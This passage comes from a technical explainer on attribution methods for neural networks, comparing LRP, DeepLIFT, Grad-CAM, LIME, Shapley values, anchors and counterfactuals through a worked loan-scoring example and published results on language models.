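Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass. It starts at the output with the score itself and hands this quantity down through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, where a contribution is the input's value times the weight of the connection. If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. An input that feeds several units adds up its shares. In symbols, with a for an input's value and w for a weight,

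R(i) = sum over units j of [a(i)·w(i,j) / (z(j) + ε·sign of z(j))] × R(j)

Here z(j) is the total input to unit j, including its bias, and ε is a small positive number. A ReLU passes its relevance back unchanged. The features' relevance scores then add up to the output score, apart from what the biases and ε absorb.

The ε limits how large the relevance shares become when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, their total is 0.1, and a relevance of 8 is split into 240 and −232. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 120 and −116, but half of the original 8 is lost. Another rule divides relevance only among the positive contributions, giving 8 and 0. This prevents very large shares but leaves out evidence against the prediction.

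Such choices affect the results. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared rules on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier, by keeping the 10% most relevant pixels of each photograph on a blurred background. The predicted class stayed the same for 41% of photographs under a rule with fixed weights, and for 47% under a rule that sets its weights by each unit's activity relative to the most active unit in its layer. Changing how the second rule scales that activity raised the share to 53%.

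For applicant B, LRP passes the whole relevance of 1 back through the cap to 2·income − debt. The contributions there are 1.8 and −0.2, out of 1.6, so the relevance scores are (1.125, −0.125, 0). This is the result of integrated gradients at a fraction of the cost, but it depends on how somebody programmed the cap. Write u for 2·income − debt. Holding u between 0 and 1 is the same as computing

max(0, u) − max(0, u − 1)

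For B the two terms are 1.6 and 0.6, and they receive relevance 1.6 and −0.6. Inside the second term, u contributed 1.6 and the constant contributed −1, so u receives −1.6 and the constant receives 1. In total u gets 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, and B's relevance scores become (0, 0, 0). Every applicant has the same score under both programs. More generally, Sarpong and Commey note that LRP with the ε rule equals gradient × input on ReLU networks without biases, so it can't fix saturation there.

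DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues used to find both DNA patterns, runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then distributes the difference in output across the input features. From the zero baseline to B, u rises by 1.6 and the capped value rises by 1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio 1/1.6 = 0.625 instead of the slope and gets (1.125, −0.125, 0) for both ways of writing the cap. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

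Even so, DeepLIFT can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed this pair:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. From a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the left-hand network and (2, −1) for the right-hand one, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The methods differ because the chain rule holds for slopes but not, in general, for the ratios of large differences that DeepLIFT and LRP use. These two methods therefore lack implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. This may not matter to somebody who wants to know how one particular network arrived at its output, but it is hard to defend to a loan applicant, since two lenders with identical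 decisions could give different reasons for them.

### Grad-CAM

Another way to avoid speckle is to stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Image networks usually contain a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers in which each grid responds to one kind of pattern and each cell to one area of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, which tends to respond to large patterns such as faces or wheels, and computes

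weight of map k = average, over its cells, of the slope of the class score

heatmap = max(0, weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …)

Suppose a map that responds to fur has the value 4 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and a map that responds to sky has the value 3 in the top right cell and a weight of −1. The weighted sums in those cells are 2 and −3. The heatmap shows 2 in the top left but 0 instead of −3 in the top right, so it omits the evidence against the class.

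Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a short backward pass, and its maps look clean because they are coarse. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps in ResNet, a common design, have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges this grid into a smooth blob, which can look more detailed than it is. For example, a blob over a dog's head can't show whether the eyes or the ears mattered.

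### Tokens and generated answers

A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient has one slope for each number in that list. To get a single relevance score per token, researchers either measure the size of the token's gradient, which discards the sign, or multiply each slope by the corresponding embedding value and add up the products, a method called gradient × input.

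Slopes are harder to interpret for text because tokens are discrete. An income can rise by a pound, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". A slope describes how the model's output would change if a token's embedding moved slightly, but the shifted embedding matches no token. Integrated gradients passes through many such points, and its usual baseline for text, an embedding of zeros, isn't a token either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend that baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

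A generated answer consists of many predictions, so the user also has to choose which score to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes gradient × input with a log-probability as the score and evaluates methods on a fixed response to each prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains the logit of each new token in turn and combines the results. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores only the first token of the answer. This is enough for "yes" or "no", but for a long answer it explains little more than the opening. Gu and colleagues study models that answer questions about images, and their method doesn't use gradients. They argue that gradients through the image-processing part are unreliable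 because an answer depends on how image and text interact.

The choice between logits and probabilities also arises here. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use logits to avoid vanishing gradients, and accept that this misses parts of the model that work by suppressing rival tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain the difference between two logits, such as those for "is" and "are", so any amount added equally to every logit cancels out.

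### Relevance rules for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and two of their components cause gradient × input to produce scores that don't add up to the model's output. One is attention, which takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one computed from each token. The weights also depend on the tokens, because the model compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each token and uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights. Attention therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For a product such as 3 × 4 = 12, gradient × input assigns 12 to each factor, so the scores add up to 24 instead of 12.

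The other component, normalisation, divides a vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the products of slope and value add up to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as where relevance fails to add up. Its remedy, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass. Both components then behave like weighted sums, so LRP's rule applies. The drawback is that relevance flows only through the values, so it doesn't reflect why the model attended to one token rather than another.

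AttnLRP, published in 2024, also takes that approach. It splits the relevance of a product equally, so two factors with a product of 12 get 6 each. It then uses gradient × input to pass the attention weights' share back through the softmax, and divides the result equally between queries and keys. Some relevance is lost at the softmax, which outputs positive weights even when all its inputs are zero and so acts partly like a bias.

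Programmers can implement both methods by making small changes to the model and then computing gradient × input. For conservative propagation, they freeze the attention weights and normalising factors. For AttnLRP's equal split, they replace each product with half of itself plus a frozen copy of the other half, which keeps the output the same but halves the gradient. Arras and colleagues found that this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the earlier AttnLRP software.

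Splitting relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the factors relevance 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two versions of a small attention network that compute the same function in different orders. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

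Newer methods use both approaches. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE (2026) among the methods that hold attention fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) sends relevance through the attention weights as well, in models that process both images and text.

### Results on language models

Arras and colleagues tested the rules on a grammar task. They asked each model to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb in about 29,000 sentences, then explained the correct choices. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit is a related method that holds attention fixed and doesn't trace relevance back through the layers between the attention steps.

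| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% | 89% |
| Conservative propagation | 69% | 74% | 69% | 75% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% | 61% |
| Gradient (size only) | 78% | 59% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

On the two Llama models, AttnLRP was far ahead and the plain gradient was barely better than chance. On GPT-2, AttnLRP scored below both methods that hold attention fixed, and the researchers could not explain why. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so. This is plausible, but a model could also get the grammatical number from another word, and an explanation that correctly showed this would score lower.

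You and colleagues compared relevance scores with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for conservative propagation, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On long reviews, it was 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. Conservative propagation did better than AttnLRP here, the reverse of the grammar test on BERT. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short reviews and behind on the long ones. Masking single tokens is also an imperfect standard, because it misses words that back each other up.

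Jantsch and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, layer-wise target propagation (LTP), starts from the output vector for the answer token and carries it backwards through attention and the other layers, giving equal weight to the content the model moves and to the mechanisms that select it. It takes one forward and one backward pass. To test it, they replaced the embeddings of the most relevant tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer, then repeated the measurement with only those tokens kept. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

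| Method | Factual completions | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Integrated gradients clearly improved on the plain gradient but did no better overall than the last layer's attention weights. AttnLRP wasn't in this comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether LTP improves on it. New methods tend to win the comparisons in the papers that introduce them. For example, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds second derivatives to capture curvature, came first on all five measures in one of its own comparisons.

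Huang and Chan found a fault in one measure used to compare relevance methods. The measure keeps each word with a probability equal to its relevance score, then checks how little the model's output changes. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words and so looks better. On film reviews, random scores ranked second out of eight methods, keeping 80 words on average while DeepLIFT kept 20.

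Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling every method's scores so that the test kept the same expected number of words for each. After the correction, no method was clearly best at finding words that were sufficient for the output on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, adapts Grad-CAM's gradient weighting to attention layers. It was the best on average at finding words whose removal changed the output, though on Mistral it scored only 0.520 to DeepLIFT's 0.517. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

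## Explaining a model from its outputs alone

Someone who can only query a model can't read its gradient, but can change an input and see how the score changes. Most black-box methods do this with masks. A mask specifies which features to keep, and the explainer replaces the others with a stand-in value, which is zero in the examples below unless stated otherwise. Applicant A has three features and therefore eight masked versions, including the original and the one with every feature replaced.

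| Features kept | Score | Weight in the LIME example |
|---|---|---|
| income, debt, distance | 0.8 | 1 |
| income, debt | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| income, distance | 1 | 0.5 |
| debt, distance | 0 | 0.5 |
| income | 1 | 0.25 |
| debt | 0 | 0.25 |
| distance | 0 | 0.25 |
| none | 0 | 0.125 |

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all work from scores like these, but they combine them differently.

### Occlusion

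Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the score falls. Without income, A scores 0 instead of 0.8, so income gets a relevance of 0.8. Without debt, A scores 1, so debt gets −0.2. Removing distance does not change the score. The relevance scores (0.8, −0.2, 0) add up to 0.6, so occlusion lacks completeness. The method needs one query per feature plus one for the original input.

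For images, the explainer usually covers a patch instead of a single pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) mapped how the probability of the correct class changed as a grey square moved across photographs. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". A strong response inside a network doesn't always show what the output depends on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel affected the prediction most.

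### LIME

Occlusion never tests two features together. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random combinations and fits a surrogate to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images:

1. Split the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or super-pixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels).
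2. Draw random masks over the pieces and query the model on each masked input.
3. Give each answer a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose a small number of pieces and fit a linear model to the answers, minimising the weighted sum of squared errors.

The coefficients of the linear model are the relevance scores. For applicant A we can use all eight masks, with weights that halve for each feature removed. The best fit is

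surrogate = 0.09 + 0.87·(income kept) − 0.13·(debt kept) + 0·(distance kept)

where each bracket is 1 if the mask keeps the feature and 0 if it doesn't. With these weights, masks that keep debt carry two thirds of the total weight. Adding income raises the score by 0.8 when debt is present and by 1 when it is absent, so income's coefficient is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 1 ≈ 0.87. Similarly, debt's coefficient is ⅔ × (−0.2) + ⅓ × 0 ≈ −0.13. The surrogate gives A a score of 0.82 instead of 0.8, so it is slightly wrong even for the applicant it is meant to explain.

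The result depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If the weight falls by a factor of 100 for each feature removed, LIME gives almost the same answer as occlusion, (0.80, −0.20, 0). If all eight masks have equal weight, it gives (0.9, −0.1, 0). Nothing in the loan model makes one of these widths correct. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, note that the width is particularly hard to set when there are many features, and cite earlier theoretical work in which changing one of LIME's settings made the coefficient of an important feature vanish. (Some versions of LIME add small random noise to the features instead of masking them, and their coefficients can agree with smoothed gradients.)

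LIME can expose a bad model that looks good in tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME attributed one prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was a spurious feature, like the snow in their experiment with huskies and wolves.

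A linear surrogate over masks can't express everything a model does. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of super-pixels can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole picture. The surrogate also fits badly when the model is strongly non-linear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user, who would otherwise see only the coefficients.

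### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, we start with every feature removed, add the features back one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in the model's score. A feature's credit depends on the order, so we average it over all orders.

For A, only the order of income and debt matters. If income comes first, it adds 1 and debt then takes away 0.2. If debt comes first, it adds 0, because the score can't fall below the floor, and income then adds 0.8. Each case covers half of the six possible orders, so the Shapley values are (0.9, −0.1, 0). They add up to 0.8, as they do for every order. In symbols, with d features and v(S) for the score when the mask keeps only the set S,

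relevance of i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction containing the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The table compares the results with those of the gradient methods.

| Method | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
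| Integrated gradients | (1.2, −0.4, 0) | (1.125, −0.125, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0.8, −0.2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| LIME, weights halving | (0.87, −0.13, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (0.9, −0.1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

All three black-box methods give B's income the whole credit, as did raising B's features from zero one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for preferring Shapley values. Among all explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the numbers reproduce the score exactly, a feature that was already absent gets zero, and a feature's relevance never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every mask. LIME breaks the first condition for A by giving 0.82. The theorem takes the scores of the masked inputs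 as given, so it doesn't determine what should replace a removed feature.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way Shapley values do. One test used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, the first symptom to arrive adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. Occlusion would give each −3, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. In this test and another about sharing prize money, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. That makes Shapley values easier to accept, but it can't show whether an explanation is faithful to a complicated model.

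Averaging can also hide a feature's effect. If the sickness score were 0 for a patient with both symptoms, each symptom would add 5 in one order and subtract 5 in the other. Both Shapley values would then be zero, although removing either symptom would change the score by 5. Amoukou and Brunel list this kind of cancellation among the weaknesses of Shapley values for single predictions.

An exact calculation needs the score for every mask, and the number of masks doubles with each feature. Three features have eight masks, but thirty have more than a billion. One way to estimate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but gives a mask that keeps s of the d features the weight

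(d − 1) / [(number of masks that keep s features) × s × (d − s)]

The formula gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. For A, the constant must be 0 and the three coefficients must sum to 0.8. The other six masks each have a weight of ⅓, and the best fit under these constraints has coefficients (0.9, −0.1, 0). With more features, KernelSHAP has to sample masks, so its coefficients are estimates.

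Unlike LIME's weights, these do not steadily decrease as inputs get further from the original. With 15 features, a mask that keeps only one feature has the same weight as a mask that removes only one, and about 1,700 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. KernelSHAP therefore relies as much on inputs that have lost almost all their features as on inputs close to the original.

Lundberg and Lee compared the estimators on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other using three out of a hundred. They repeated each estimate 200 times for each number of queries. KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than sampling feature orders did to reach similar accuracy, while LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

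### Rules and counterfactuals

Relevance scores don't show which other inputs they apply to. In a film review, "not" counts in favour of a positive rating when it precedes "bad" and against one when it precedes "good", so a reader who sees the explanation for only one review may draw the wrong conclusion about another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, therefore proposed in *Anchors* (2018) that a prediction be explained with a rule that has explicit conditions. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. Its precision is the share of inputs that get that answer, among sampled inputs that satisfy the rule. Its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy the rule.

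Suppose the lender approves every score of 0.5 or more. One possible anchor for A is "income at least 0.6 and debt at most 0.4". Anyone who satisfies this rule and lives within 0.9 of a branch scores at least 0.8. The lender rejects applicants at distance 1 whatever their finances, so if 4% of the sampled applicants live at that distance, the rule has a precision of 96%. This is above the 95% that Ribeiro and colleagues require, so A could receive the rule without learning about the distance penalty. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with less than perfect precision rules out nothing about a model's other predictions if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

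To find an anchor, the program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it keeps the ten most precise candidates, concentrating its queries on those hardest to tell apart. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules found earlier.

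Ribeiro and colleagues tested with 26 students whether explanations helped people predict a model's answers on new cases. For a model that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68% of the time after one LIME explanation. But they made predictions on only 43% of cases, compared with 89% with LIME. After a second explanation, accuracy on this model was about the same, at 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME, but on a model of reoffending it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. Anchors are less useful near a decision boundary, where a rule may need so many conditions that it applies to almost nobody. For one person whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57, the rule had nine conditions.

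A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input for which the model would have given a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such an input x′, they minimise

λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + distance from x to x′

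and increase λ until the score is close enough to the target. They ran the search with gradients, which needs white-box access, but somebody with only queries can also look for counterfactuals by trial and error.

Applicant A got the loan, so a counterfactual shows what would have led the lender to reject A. An income just below 0.45, a debt just above 0.7, or a distance just above 0.93 would have been enough. These are changes of about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.73, so income gives the nearest counterfactual if all features count equally. Wachter and colleagues instead recommend dividing each change by a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. If distances vary five times as much as incomes and debts, the change in distance counts as 0.73/5 = 0.146, and distance gives the nearest counterfactual. A would then learn about the penalty, but only because of how the explainer scaled the changes.

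Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the person can't change. They also warn that a feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still matter. For example, they trained a network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and exam results. Its counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, although the same network made both sets of predictions. For images, the nearest input with a different label often differs from the original by changes too small to see, which doesn't help explain the original prediction.

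### What it means to remove a feature

The stand-in value acts as the baseline. If we replace A's removed features with the average applicant's values from earlier (income 0.5, debt 0.3 and distance 0.4) instead of zeros, none of A's masked versions reaches the floor, the cap or the penalty. The model is then linear across all of them, so occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all give (0.2, −0.1, 0), as gradient × input did. For income, this change of stand-in value affects the result far more than the choice among the three methods.

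Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common ways to fill in a removed feature. The explainer can use one reference value, as above. The marginal approach averages over values from other people in the data, ignoring how those values relate to the features the mask keeps. The conditional approach averages only over values that are likely given the kept features.

Suppose one in ten of the lender's past applicants lived at distance 1, where the penalty is 1, and the rest lived within 0.9. With the marginal approach, removing A's distance lowers the average score by 0.1, so distance gets a Shapley value of 0.1. This correctly explains part of why A scores higher than past applicants do on average, but it is not the effect of a small move, which is zero.

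The conditional approach can credit a feature that the model never uses. If people who live near a branch tend to have higher incomes, knowing only that A lives nearby raises A's expected score. Distance then gets a positive Shapley value even if the lender deletes the penalty from the formula. Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional approaches agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define their values with the conditional approach, but for KernelSHAP they simplify the calculation by assuming independence. When features are correlated, KernelSHAP therefore estimates different values from the ones they define.

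Amoukou and Brunel show that problems remain even when features are independent and the calculation is exact. Suppose a lender uses one formula for existing customers, based on income and debt, and another for new customers, based on savings and years in work. An existing customer with unusually large savings can get a positive relevance for savings, because some masks hide the customer's status and so bring in the formula for new customers. Changing this customer's savings alone would have no effect. Amoukou and Brunel argue that a local explanation shouldn't credit such a feature, and they find that LIME has the same fault.

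Masked inputs, such as a photograph with a grey square or a review with half its words missing, can be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the relevance scores partly reflect how the model handles unusual inputs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that uses random pixel values instead of grey. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made their anchor samples more natural by replacing removed words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, they kept some super-pixels of a beagle and filled in the rest from another picture. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% in pictures where the dog was underwater or had a human body. This revealed something about the network, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the images were unrealistic, and they consider finding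 realistic replacements a challenge for every method of this kind.

### Grouping pixels and words

The explainer must first decide which pixels or words to mask together, because removing one pixel at a time hardly affects most image classifiers. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), astronomers studied networks that detect galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The bent images appear at a characteristic distance from the galaxy's centre, so the astronomers masked rings five pixels wide and discs of increasing size. They chose these shapes using knowledge of the subject that a general-purpose program wouldn't have.

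The size of the pieces also affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occlusion with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds that 35 pixels gives a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, which is a judgement about how the map looks. A large square can cover an eye and an ear at once, so the map can't show which one mattered. Small squares can miss evidence that appears twice in the image, since covering one copy leaves the other visible.

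### How many queries an explanation needs

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 queries. Explaining one prediction by Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

Using fewer queries makes the answer depend on which masks the program draws. Suppose two people each explain applicant A with a linear surrogate and four queries. The first queries the full input and the three versions with one feature removed, and gets (0.8, −0.2, 0). The second queries the full input, income alone, debt alone and the empty input, and gets (1, 0, −0.2), which wrongly attributes debt's effect to distance. Both surrogates fit their four scores exactly, so a perfect fit to the sampled masks doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook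 the uncertainty in LIME's fitting process. Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable but not more accurate.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, investigate how many queries any method would need, however clever it was. They treat the explanation as a message sent through a noisy channel. The message is which k of the d features are relevant, and identifying one set among all the possible ones takes

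log₂(number of ways to choose k features out of d)

bits of information. Each query supplies at most a certain number of bits on average, which they call the channel's capacity. Their theorem concerns what happens as the amount of information needed and the number of queries grow together. If the explanation needs more bits per query than the capacity, the probability of finding exactly the right set tends to zero. This holds for every way of analysing the answers, even if the explainer chooses each query in the light of the earlier ones. If it needs fewer bits than the capacity, and the model behaves like a linear function plus random noise, a search through all possible sets succeeds with a probability that tends to one.

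Suppose 5 out of 100 features are relevant. There are 75,287,520 possible sets of 5, so identifying the right one takes 26.2 bits of information. If we assume each query supplies half a bit, the explainer needs at least 53 queries. Karakaya and Ercetin's formula for a linear model with noise gives half a bit per query when the relevant features and the noise cause equal variance in the answers. With 40 queries, the explainer would get at most 20 bits. It could still pick the right set by luck, but Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that it would be wrong at least a fifth of the time if all the sets were equally likely beforehand.

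Splitting the same input into 200 features raises the requirement only to 31.2 bits, or 63 queries. Estimating a separate relevance score for every feature takes more queries, and the number needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. Karakaya and Ercetin use this difference to explain why LIME, which keeps only a few features, can succeed with fewer queries than KernelSHAP.

Tests of the theory used artificial models whose relevant features were known. In one experiment, 2 out of 12 features were relevant, and identifying them takes about 6 bits of information. An exhaustive search through all 66 pairs began to succeed at about the number of queries the theory predicted. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more queries, and an ordinary regression like KernelSHAP's needed the most. Some failures of the standard methods are therefore avoidable, because the model's outputs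 already contain enough information to identify the relevant features.

Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that summed the brightness of the face, with some noise. With 800 queries, an explanation based on about 60 super-pixels found the face, while one based on roughly 10,000 separate pixels didn't. With 300 queries, the explanations were accurate for small numbers of super-pixels but deteriorated rapidly between about 150 and 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to the limit on information. But the explanations came from a regression with one coefficient per super-pixel, and such regressions tend to fail when there are about as many coefficients as data points, so either could be the cause. A further test supports their account better, because a sparse regression became much less accurate once the explanation needed more information than they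 estimated the queries had supplied.

The limit applies less clearly to trained networks, which usually return the same answer for the same input. Karakaya and Ercetin treat a network's departures from a linear surrogate as random noise, and say that this gives a lower bound on the capacity. Proving that an explanation is impossible requires an upper bound, because a method that accounted for the departures might extract more information from each query. The result is more directly relevant to methods that use only a linear surrogate. When Karakaya and Ercetin removed the noise from an artificial model and added interactions between features, both kinds of linear regression still made errors, even when the interactions were weaker than the linear part.

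## What access to the inside of a model adds

Applicant A's income has a relevance of 2 or 1.2 under white-box methods and 0.8, 0.87 or 0.9 under black-box methods. The numbers differ because each method measures the effect of a different change to A's application, not because of access to the inside of the model. Someone who can only query the model could measure all of these effects.

| Method | Relevance scores for A | Change it measures | Queries needed |
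|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0) | A tiny step in one feature | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.2, −0.4, 0) | Tiny steps in one feature, at points on the line from zero to A | 4 per point |
| Occlusion | (0.8, −0.2, 0) | Setting one feature to zero | 4 |
| LIME, weights halving | (0.87, −0.13, 0) | Setting groups of features to zero, with small groups counting most | 8 |
| Shapley values | (0.9, −0.1, 0) | Adding the features back in every order | 8 |

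### Finding a gradient with queries

To estimate A's gradient by finite differences, we query the model with A's application and then with three copies of it, each with one feature raised by 0.01. The original scores 0.80, and the copies score 0.82 with more income, 0.79 with more debt and 0.80 with more distance. Dividing the changes in score by 0.01 gives (2, −1, 0), the same gradient that backpropagation computed.

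The answer is exact because the loan model is linear near A. For other models, the answer depends on the size of the step, a choice that backpropagation doesn't require. Even with the loan model, a step of 0.15 in income takes A past the cap and gives a slope of 1.33. If the lender rounds scores to two decimal places, a step of 0.001 gives a slope of 0, because 0.802 becomes 0.80.

Some lenders reveal only the decision. Small steps from A then don't change what the explainer sees, but it can use A's counterfactuals, which lower income by about 0.15 or raise debt by about 0.3. The score is linear over these ranges, so income's slope must be about twice the size of debt's. The decisions alone can't show how large either slope is.

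Four queries take little time, but estimating the gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels requires 150,529. At a hundredth of a second each, these take about 25 minutes, whereas backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. Casper and colleagues describe the same inefficiency in attacks on AI systems, which search for inputs that make a system fail. Some black-box attacks estimate gradients from many queries, although white-box access would provide more precise gradients immediately.

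Access to the inside of a model makes input gradients faster to compute and more precise, but it adds no new kind of information. The gradient is a limit of differences between outputs, so two networks that give the same score to every input also have the same gradient at every input, whatever their weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation, by contrast, gave applicant B different relevance scores for two ways of writing the same cap, so its scores contain information about the inside of the model.

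### Eight methods as local fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), show that eight methods from both families do the same job. Each fits a linear model g to the original model f at random points z around the input. The methods differ in how they choose the points and in what they try to match. Some match the scores and others match the slopes:

matching scores: minimise the average of [f(z) − g(z)]²

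matching slopes: minimise the average squared distance between the gradients of f and g at z

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the single gradient closest to a collection of gradients, measured by squared distance, is their average. Matching slopes at copies of the input with added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise therefore gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking the noise towards zero gives the plain gradient. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also matches slopes, at points made by multiplying the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion match scores, at points made by multiplying each feature by either 0 or 1.

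Only methods that match the model's slopes need gradients. With Gaussian noise, however, matching slopes gives the same answer as matching outputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad agrees in expectation with C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of masking them. Their results therefore converge as the number of noisy copies grows.

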